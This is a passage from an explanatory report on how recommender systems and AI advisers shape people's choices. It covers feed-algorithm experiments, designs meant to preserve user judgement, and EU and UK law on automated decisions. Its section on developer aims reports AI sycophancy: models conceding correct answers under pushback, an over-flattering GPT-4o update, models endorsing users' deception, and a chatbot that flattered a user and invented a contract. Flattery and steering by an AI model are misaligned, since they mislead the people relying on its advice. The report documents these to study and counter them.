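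Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but gives it 3.4 after seeing the service's prediction that she'll give it four. The service then overestimates how much she likes such programmes. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that ratings biased in this way give a system an inaccurate view of people's preferences, and could let someone manipulate ratings. Showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, but no design they tried removed it.

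A viewer who sees a high predicted rating may enjoy the programme more, or may only report a higher number. Part of the effect seems to arise because the prediction and the viewer's answer use the same scale. Someone hesitating between three and four stars may take the prediction as a hint about what four stars means. But ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of the team's research, reports that displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay, so the shared scale can't be the whole explanation. Even then, people may be reasonably guessing that the system knows something about quality. The experiments are good evidence that a displayed prediction can change what people say they like and what they'd pay for it, but weaker evidence of a lasting change in taste, since people gave their ratings straight after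 viewing.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied politics, where it is fairly clear what to measure. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that field experiments are rare because they generally require the platform to cooperate.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users, with Meta's cooperation, from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) reports the results of the three-month study, which had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil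 content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Two related experiments, in which people saw fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

If a feed algorithm changed someone's political opinions years ago, turning it off now might not change them back, so a study that only turns the algorithm off could miss its effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested turning an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed, to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

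| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

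Turning the algorithm on moved an index of these and similar opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population past about 5% of other people. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

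Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). It also showed somewhat more conservative content. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of users who had never switched.

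The table fits this explanation, since after seven weeks people who had switched to the algorithm looked much like those who had used it all along. But the two groups weren't formed at random. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and may have differed in other ways that made them easier to influence. The opinion shifts seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the study was too small to be sure.

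X's algorithm therefore seems to have moved some people's opinions in a direction they hadn't asked for. It is less clear whether the company intended this. The experiment took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the platform's previous owners. This could be another case of unintended steering.

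### Changing what a feed contains

Two other teams changed the posts people saw without changing which feed they used. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others over the course of a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

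People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt colder by 2.5 degrees. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, though, so the true effects could be very small. Reducing exposure by 91% also changed feelings about as much as increasing it by 23%, which is odd if only the number of hostile posts matters. Anger and sadness changed while people used the feed, but not detectably in the survey afterwards.

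In that survey, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74% includes people in the control groups, whose feeds weren't reordered. Still, it seems unlikely that many people in the other groups worked out what the extension was doing.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines YouTube, which critics have accused of radicalising its viewers. The researchers built an imitation of the site with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, people chose the next from four suggestions. Two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. A fourth study gave people fixed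 sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. The four studies had 8,883 participants in total.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but opinions hardly changed. In one of the studies, conservatives shifted by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. Most other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero.

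The slant may have had little effect on opinions because it made little difference to what each person saw. People chose at most four videos, so an increase of 12 percentage points replaces only about half a video per person. Session length seems a weaker explanation. Sessions averaged only 23 minutes, but the opinions of moderates still depended on whether the researchers had started them on a liberal or a conservative video, so the videos could persuade people in that time.

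### Why the results differ

Seven weeks with the algorithm changed X users' opinions, while three months without it had no detectable effect on Facebook users. The length of the experiments alone can't explain this difference. The direction of the switch probably matters more, since people can keep the accounts, habits and opinions they picked up from an algorithm after it is turned off. But the platforms and years also differed, and nobody has tested turning the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it.

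An algorithm's effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Many Americans have identified with the same party for decades, but few had a settled opinion in 2023 about investigations that were still unfolding, so an algorithm could easily change those opinions without changing party identification. This doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in hostility towards the other party when Gauthier and colleagues found none. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted exactly the posts that should affect hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, which changed many things at once, including how much entertainment people saw.

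The effects are small by the usual standards. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, accepts this in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, and people have used such feeds for years. Nobody knows whether opinions would keep drifting with longer use, or shift once and stop when a user has followed all the activists who interest him. The similarity between new and long-standing users of X's algorithm hints at a single shift.

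These experiments also miss effects that appear only when a whole platform changes. If anger gets attention, people learn to write angrier posts, which also reach users with chronological feeds. An experiment that gives different feeds to a few thousand people can't detect this, because everyone in it reads posts written for the same algorithm. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook and Instagram study, and it applies equally to the X experiments.

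The experiments also do not test whether recommender systems learn to change people's tastes because doing so brings more clicks later. A feed algorithm can shift opinions without having learned this. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to a version that maximizes immediate clicks or one that maximizes clicks over the long term, then compare their tastes. The X study comes closest so far because it surveyed opinions outside the feed, but views about a war or a prosecution may change more easily than a taste in music or a wish to retire early.

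### The case that recommenders widen choice

Defenders of recommenders can point out that nobody can search millions of songs unaided. Klimashevskaia links this to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, the limits on how much people can consider when they decide. Before streaming, listeners depended on the radio, record shops and a few friends. A system that finds them a Malian guitarist they would never have heard of gives them a new option, and they can always skip the track.

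Political content on X offers some support for this. A chronological feed mostly shows people posts from accounts they already follow, while X's algorithm adds posts from accounts they don't. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm gave Democrats slightly more variety, raising the conservative share of the political content they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. It gave Republicans and Independents slightly less, because it raised their conservative share from 52.4% to 54.2%.

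People also narrow their own choices. In the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. Milli and colleagues found something similar when they built a third Twitter feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common in both feeds. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore give them a more one-sided view than one based on their clicks. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more polite tweets from the other side to choose from might do better.

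Recommender systems do not always widen people's choices. Guess and colleagues found that Facebook users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences when the algorithm was off. Whether a recommender widens choice depends on what it replaces and what the company has set it to maximise.

A recommender can widen each person's choice while making people more alike. Klimashevskaia lists a bias towards popular items among the common faults of these systems, and posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If ten friends each listen to ten bands that none of the others know, and a streaming service introduces them all to the same five popular bands, each friend's taste broadens to fifteen bands. But if they then give half their listening time to the new five, the original hundred bands lose half of the time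 these friends spent on them.

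## Designs meant to keep judgement with the person

A streaming service could easily cap how much of a listener's week goes to the same five bands. Defining what would make the rest of his listening his own choice is much harder. Inspecting an app can't show whether its users would accept, on reflection, how they came to want something, but the tests of autonomy depend on conditions that a designer can create and an auditor can check.

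| Condition | What a designer can do | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives are in view | Argue for every sound option, or show where other choices lead | Whether the person can name an option the system didn't favour |
| The person judged before the advice | Ask for her answer first | Whether a record of that answer exists |
| She has the skill to judge | Leave her whole tasks and regular practice | How well she does without the system |
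| She has the time | Slow down the decisions that matter | How long she spends, and whether she ever changes anything |
| She would accept the adviser's aims | State the aims and train the system to follow them | Whether the system keeps to them when tested |

Skill and time are matters of competence, while the other three have more to do with authenticity because they give a person something to compare with the system's reasons.

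### Judging before the advice

In design, a cognitive forcing function, a term from medicine, is an interruption that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they clicked. Others saw the AI's answer straight away, with an explanation or a note on how certain the AI was.

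Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, though they may have needed the help least.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling when to follow it. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The review by Raees and Papangelis covers a wider range of measures meant to improve reliance, including explanations. Of its 22 studies,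 7 reported a positive effect, 5 a negative one and 6 no explicit effect, with some overlap.

Making a first judgement may protect people even less when no answer is correct. In the analysts' trial, people who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Recording their first judgement was still useful, because otherwise nobody could have known that they switched. A saver who writes down her retirement age and the loss she could bear before she opens the app can later see what the app changed. But if she writes the note after a month of reading the app's articles, it may already include worries she picked up from them.

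### Why explanations often fail

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Many designers have hoped that explanations would instead let people spot bad advice for themselves. Buijsman and colleagues cite similar results for popular explanation techniques, which didn't help users reject wrong outputs or predict what a system would do with a new case.

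Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily help them. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but most found its running account of its reasoning impossible to follow. One, who had no technical background, had given up evaluating it and said, "I basically trust it."

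Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Suppose a saver's app is wrong one time in twenty, a mistake costs her $200, and careful checking would catch half of the mistakes. Checking is then worth

$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times \$200 = \$5$$

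If checking an AI's answer takes half an hour, a person might sensibly skip it. An explanation that takes just as long to study doesn't change this, but one that points to the relevant line of a fee table might. In experiments where people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

This remedy works only when there is an error that checking could reveal. The analyst who reads why yield per hectare is a good measure of productivity will correctly find the explanation sound, but she would have found the explanation for yield per dollar equally sound. When both options are reasonable, explaining only one amounts to arguing for it, and a clearer explanation is more persuasive.

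### Arguments for every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes that a person tell the AI system which options she is considering, and that the system give evidence for and against each one instead of leading with a recommendation. He calls this approach evaluative AI.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version of this for *Towards the New XAI*, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

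$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis is false})}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a buyer thinks that a house belongs in the top price band. If 60% of houses in that band have a large garden, compared with 20% of other houses, a large garden has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10% of them lack a garage, compared with 40% of others, a missing garage has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the two features are independent, the combined evidence is slightly against the top band, and a system that only gave recommendations would recommend a lower one. But a buyer who sees both weights and knows that everyone on this street parks for free can discount the missing garage.

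In the researchers' experiments, people who received evidence this way were more accurate and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected correct suggestions slightly more often than those who received a recommendation.

Leaving out the recommendation may also help people learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments on decisions about nutrition. People made better decisions when they got a recommendation with an explanation, but they learned nothing, even when they had to choose before seeing it. People who got only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves made better decisions and also learned.

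The analysts' trial led to similar proposals. IT之家 reports that the researchers want agents to present the strongest arguments for both sides, or to ask for the user's position first. Turner suggests a remedy that analysts can use today, a standing instruction in the file that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The instruction would require the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

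An agent can also show where other choices would have led. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent to price aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a price that matches the website, and the teacher checks it and buys the tickets. At the door, the teacher faces a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. The teacher had checked everything the agent did but missed this assumption because nothing on the screen suggested that residence affected the price.

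The researchers tested the idea on data analysis with 48 people. Participants first predicted the answer to a question. They then saw either a single AI analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was extreme, or several analyses that made different defensible choices. Those who saw several gave the extreme result less weight and ended up closer to the middle of the range. People rarely thought of specific alternatives unprompted. The extra analyses took more mental effort, and showing nine instead of three added little benefit.

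This is good evidence that people anchor on whichever path an agent takes, but weaker evidence that the alternatives led them to apply their own values, because they may have just averaged the numbers on the screen. The researchers also drew the alternatives from a set of choices that experts had validated. In ordinary use, an agent would probably write the list itself and could leave out alternatives that its own bias makes seem unimportant.

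### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen.

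In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI may not be to blame. The study had no comparison centres without it, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The strongest reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, lower than their unaided rate before. That gap could be chance, but a helpful tool should raise the rate. Something other than lost skill may therefore have reduced detection in every examination,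 or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated by more than the AI could make up for.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively on days without them. That would be just as bad for the patients, but the remedy would differ, because a habit of attention might return within days while a lost skill might need retraining. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all look for growths in the same recordings.

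### Separate jobs, warnings and practice

Buijsman and colleagues don't think doctors and other users should have to rely on willpower to keep their skills. Their first proposal is to end the arrangement in which the person and the AI have the same task and the person is there to correct the AI. People are bad at catching the AI's failures because they are rare and hard to see. In research they cite, drivers who trusted a self-driving system reacted more slowly, but drivers who steered for themselves while the system changed the pressure in the pedal and nudged the wheel did not.

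In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. Either could flag the scan, and the arrangement found more cancers. If each reader catches 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. False alarms also increase. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, together they wrongly flag almost 10%. The radiologist stays in practice by reading every scan, and judges each one without having seen the AI's advice. A saver can't divide her decision as neatly, but she could set the level of risk herself and let the system compare fees.

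Their second proposal is to build in defeaters, pieces of information that give a user reason to doubt an output. The system could warn a doctor that a patient is unlike anyone in its training data, or that some of the painkillers on a patient's record came from a vet. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 50 are unusual. It gets 30% of the unusual cases wrong and 4% of the rest, so it makes 15 errors on the unusual cases and 38 on the others. Warnings on the unusual cases let a doctor find up to 28% of all errors by checking 5% of the cases. But the other 38 errors come with no warning, and a doctor who takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety may check those cases less than she did before. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that defeaters still lack empirical support.

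Where the tasks can't be separated, they recommend regular practice without the AI, like the training that pilots have to repeat. Some people already do this on their own. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, describes an early-career biologist who chose to limit their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. It is not known whether such practice preserves the skill of supervising an AI. It would also be wasted on skills that people no longer need, such as long division.

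To protect values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest occasional friction that prompts people to reflect, along with systems that adapt to each user's values. A streaming service might ask a listener every few months whether he is happy with how his taste has changed. Adapting to his values is riskier, because the service has to infer them. If it infers them from two years of techno that it chose for him, it will adapt to values it helped to produce.

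### What developers ask of their assistants

Even a person with alternatives, skill and time can be badly served by an adviser working for someone else. Two leading developers have published the aims they want their assistants to have.

OpenAI's Model Spec aims to keep judgement with the user, and has treated human agency as a central value since an update in October 2026. A version from 2025 already forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, so even an honest case for one option could be steering if it left out the case for the other. But the rule was about the assistant's own agenda. If a pension provider that is a customer of OpenAI instructs the assistant to favour its funds, the agenda is the provider's.

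Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect a whole society. The constitution accepts reliance on the model if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in programming. This standard is close to the account of authenticity that philosophers have used to defend deference.

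The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is a sensible rule against deliberate manipulation, but it wouldn't catch an unintended bias. An agent that always suggests yield per hectare isn't concealing anything, and it may have no information about how consistently it makes that suggestion.

Writing an aim down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The clearest evidence is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants. When users questioned its correct answers, one early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Training was part of the cause, because human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them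 to a correct one.

OpenAI had told its models not to flatter users well before April 2025, but an update to GPT-4o that month was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. Newer models may do better, but the incentive to flatter remains as long as developers learn from what users like.

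Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that sycophancy can do the same harm whether a system is warm or cool, because the harm builds up through many small affirmations over a long relationship. If they are right, looking only for gushing language or grading single replies will miss much of it. Their argument is conceptual, without data, but it fits the case of the security guard whose chatbot praised his poems for months before it invented a contract.

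Asking for the user's position first can also backfire if the assistant is sycophantic. If a saver says she likes the technology fund, the assistant will give her reasons to favour it. She will have judged first, as the designers wanted, but hearing her own view repeated will make her more confident in it. The app could avoid this by recording her answer and withholding it from the model until the model has set out the arguments. This would also help if the assistant were set to sell her something, since it would have less information for tailoring its pitch.

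### Whether an assistant can have no lean

An assistant that never recommends anything still has to put one option first. A coding agent has to calculate one measure of productivity before the other, and the number shown first may anchor the user's later judgements. Someone also has to decide which options to include. Neutrality is desirable only among sound options, and identifying those takes judgement. An adviser that was neutral between two index funds holding the same shares would not be useful if one charged twice as much as the other.

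In the analysts' trial, the agent made nearly the same choices in every run, even when nobody had told it to favour anything. Developers could make it choose at random which option to discuss first. The effect would then cancel out across thousands of users, and ten teams would no longer reach the same conclusion because they shared a model, though the random order would still steer each analyst.

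An assistant could also lean towards the option that the user's stated values imply, but the same values can often support either option. Park and colleagues built one of their advisers to share a person's reasons but recommend against the decision that the person's values favoured. The most realistic aim is probably an assistant that leans only weakly towards one option, makes that lean easy to see and presents the best case against it.

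### The price of friction

These designs all take effort, and some take time. The radiologists who answered first didn't take longer, but that may be because they had to read the X-ray anyway. A user who asked an agent to plan a trip so that she wouldn't have to think about it will be annoyed by five requests for her opinion and may start to click through them, which would train her to ignore warnings.

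One way to limit the burden is to use time people would otherwise spend waiting. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel for users waiting for an agent to finish. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked. If someone is building an app for a shared dinner, for example, Sidecar can suggest other ways of assigning the dishes. In a trial with 16 people, users reported considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of, and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported more mental work, especially when the suggestions ran too far ahead of the task. The trial was small and relied partly on self-reports, so it doesn't establish that people's decisions became more their own.

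Friction can also make decisions worse. Suppose that there are two options, one of them correct, and that the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. A forcing design lowers the rate at which people accept wrong advice by $w$, and the rate at which they accept right advice by $r$. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,w - a\,r$$

so the design helps only if

$$a < \frac{w}{w+r}$$

If a design cuts people's acceptance of wrong advice by 30 percentage points and of right advice by 10, it improves their accuracy only when the AI is right less than 75% of the time. Their accuracy rises by 6 percentage points with an AI that is right 60% of the time, but falls by 6 with one that is right 90% of the time.

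As AI systems become more accurate, it becomes harder to defend slowing people down in every case when the question has a correct answer. A hospital that slows its doctors to protect their autonomy may miss tumours as a result. It would do better to slow them only when a case comes with a warning, and to protect their skills through separate practice.

Adding friction to a choice between sound options doesn't reduce accuracy. An analyst who stops for two minutes to consider how to measure productivity loses only that time. Designers therefore have most reason to add friction to the few choices that depend on values or open judgement, and to let the system handle the rest. This requires the system to recognise such choices, which nobody has shown it can do reliably.

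### The flip test as a routine audit

Herdagdelen and colleagues conclude that people will need ways to measure deference if human judgement is to remain a real check on AI. A firm could use their flip test as a regular audit, on decisions where its own experts agree that two options are defensible. To avoid experimenting on clients, it could mix practice cases into ordinary work, after telling staff in general terms that it will do so.

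The audit needs a fair number of decisions. If about half of people choose each option, the gap between the two groups has a margin of error of 10 percentage points when

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = 0.10$$

This gives an $n$ of about 192 decisions per group, or 384 in total. The study needs more if the same few people make many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A large firm could collect this many in a few months, but a small one would have to pool its results with other firms.

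The firm should also run the agent many times without any assigned lean, to see what it favours when left alone. Let $g$ be the gap on the flip test, $b$ the share of people who would choose option A unaided, and $l$ the share of runs in which the agent favours A. If nobody goes against the agent out of contrariness, the share who end up choosing A is roughly

$$(1-g)\,b + g\,l$$

Suppose that unaided people would split evenly and the agent always favours A. With a gap of 0.72, as in the analysts' trial, 86% choose A. If better design cuts the gap to 0.2, the share falls to 60%. With the 0.72 gap, an agent that favoured each option half the time would leave the split at 50%, but it would still determine most people's choices.

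A large gap doesn't show whether people weighed the agent's argument. The firm can learn more by repeating the test with the best case for the other option also on the screen. If the gap shrinks a lot, people had been following the agent largely because they saw only one side. If it barely changes, they may be following whatever the agent prefers, regardless of the arguments.

A small gap would show that the agent's leaning isn't determining the choice, but not that the person chose well or for her own reasons. An analyst can pass without thinking about the farms, either by always using the measure she learned at university or by ignoring the agent out of dislike. A company could also pass by training its agent to give advice too vague to follow, which would leave people independent but without help. The audit should therefore be paired with a test of whether people still accept the agent's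 advice when it is plainly right.

The flip test also covers only the options that the auditors thought to include. A saver might pass every time because she chooses between the two funds on her screen independently of the app, even though the app selected those two from three hundred. To test the effect of that selection, the auditors would have to randomise which funds the app leaves out.

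## What the law counts as real human involvement

An audit can measure how much of a decision the person controls, but lawmakers have mostly asked only whether a human took part at all. The best-known rules also protect people affected by someone else's decision, such as loan applicants, rather than people like the saver, who makes a decision about her own money.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person must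 be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to step in.

Under EU regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), a decision still counts as "solely" automated if staff routinely apply the system's output without influencing the result. A bank therefore can't escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

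It is easier to check that a reviewer has authority and competence than that they influenced the decision, and a reviewer may have both without using them. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's credit assessment. He warns that such people may "rubber stamp" the system's answer, sometimes to reduce their own responsibility. He adds that many of the risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, which makes it awkward to limit legal rules to "solely" automated decisions.

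### How a credit score became a decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

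If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to give OQ a proper explanation, because the agency hadn't decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score. A German court therefore asked whether calculating the score is already an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice examined three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that this term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed, since software had produced the score. Third, it must significantly affect the person, and here the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score was therefore itself a decision, and SCHUFA could lawfully produce it only under one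 of the exceptions in Article 22. The Court warned that a narrower reading would let companies get around the article when one calculates the score and another acts on it.

Under the ruling, the decision is made when the outcome is more or less settled, even if a bank employee signs the letter later. This is close to the idea behind the flip test. But the Court didn't define "strongly", so it's unclear whether the word covers a lender that follows the score in 80% of cases. The argument about getting around the law also applies less well when a bank runs its own scoring system, because the bank can then explain the score itself.

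### Attempts to rewrite the test

Article 22 is unchanged as of early December 2026, but a proposal to amend it is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under one change to the contract exception, a bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

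The EU's data protection regulators want the text to keep automated decisions forbidden in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes the Article as a right again but includes the point about contracts in its preamble. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October. Negotiations have to wait until the European Parliament agrees on its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

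The change on contracts would make it easier for banks to lend without any human involvement. It would also give them less reason to keep an employee who only clicks "confirm". An applicant whose bank openly automates its decisions at least has a clear right to contest them.

The UK has already changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The EU has a similar test only in guidance. But the test matters less in the UK now because the Act also lifted the general ban on automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. A company that automates other significant decisions must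 tell people, let them comment, and give them a way to reach a human and contest the result.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Makers must design these systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

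None of these duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the member states gave final approval to an amendment of the Act in June 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

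Article 14 is about what supervisors are able to do, and a supervisor can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. Warnings did little to protect people in the experiments on disclosure. A bank could train every loan officer about automation bias, comply with the Article, and still have officers who miss nearly every error.

### Rules about influence

Two other EU rules come closer to the saver's situation, because they cover influence on people who make their own choices. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone it. It bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

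- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
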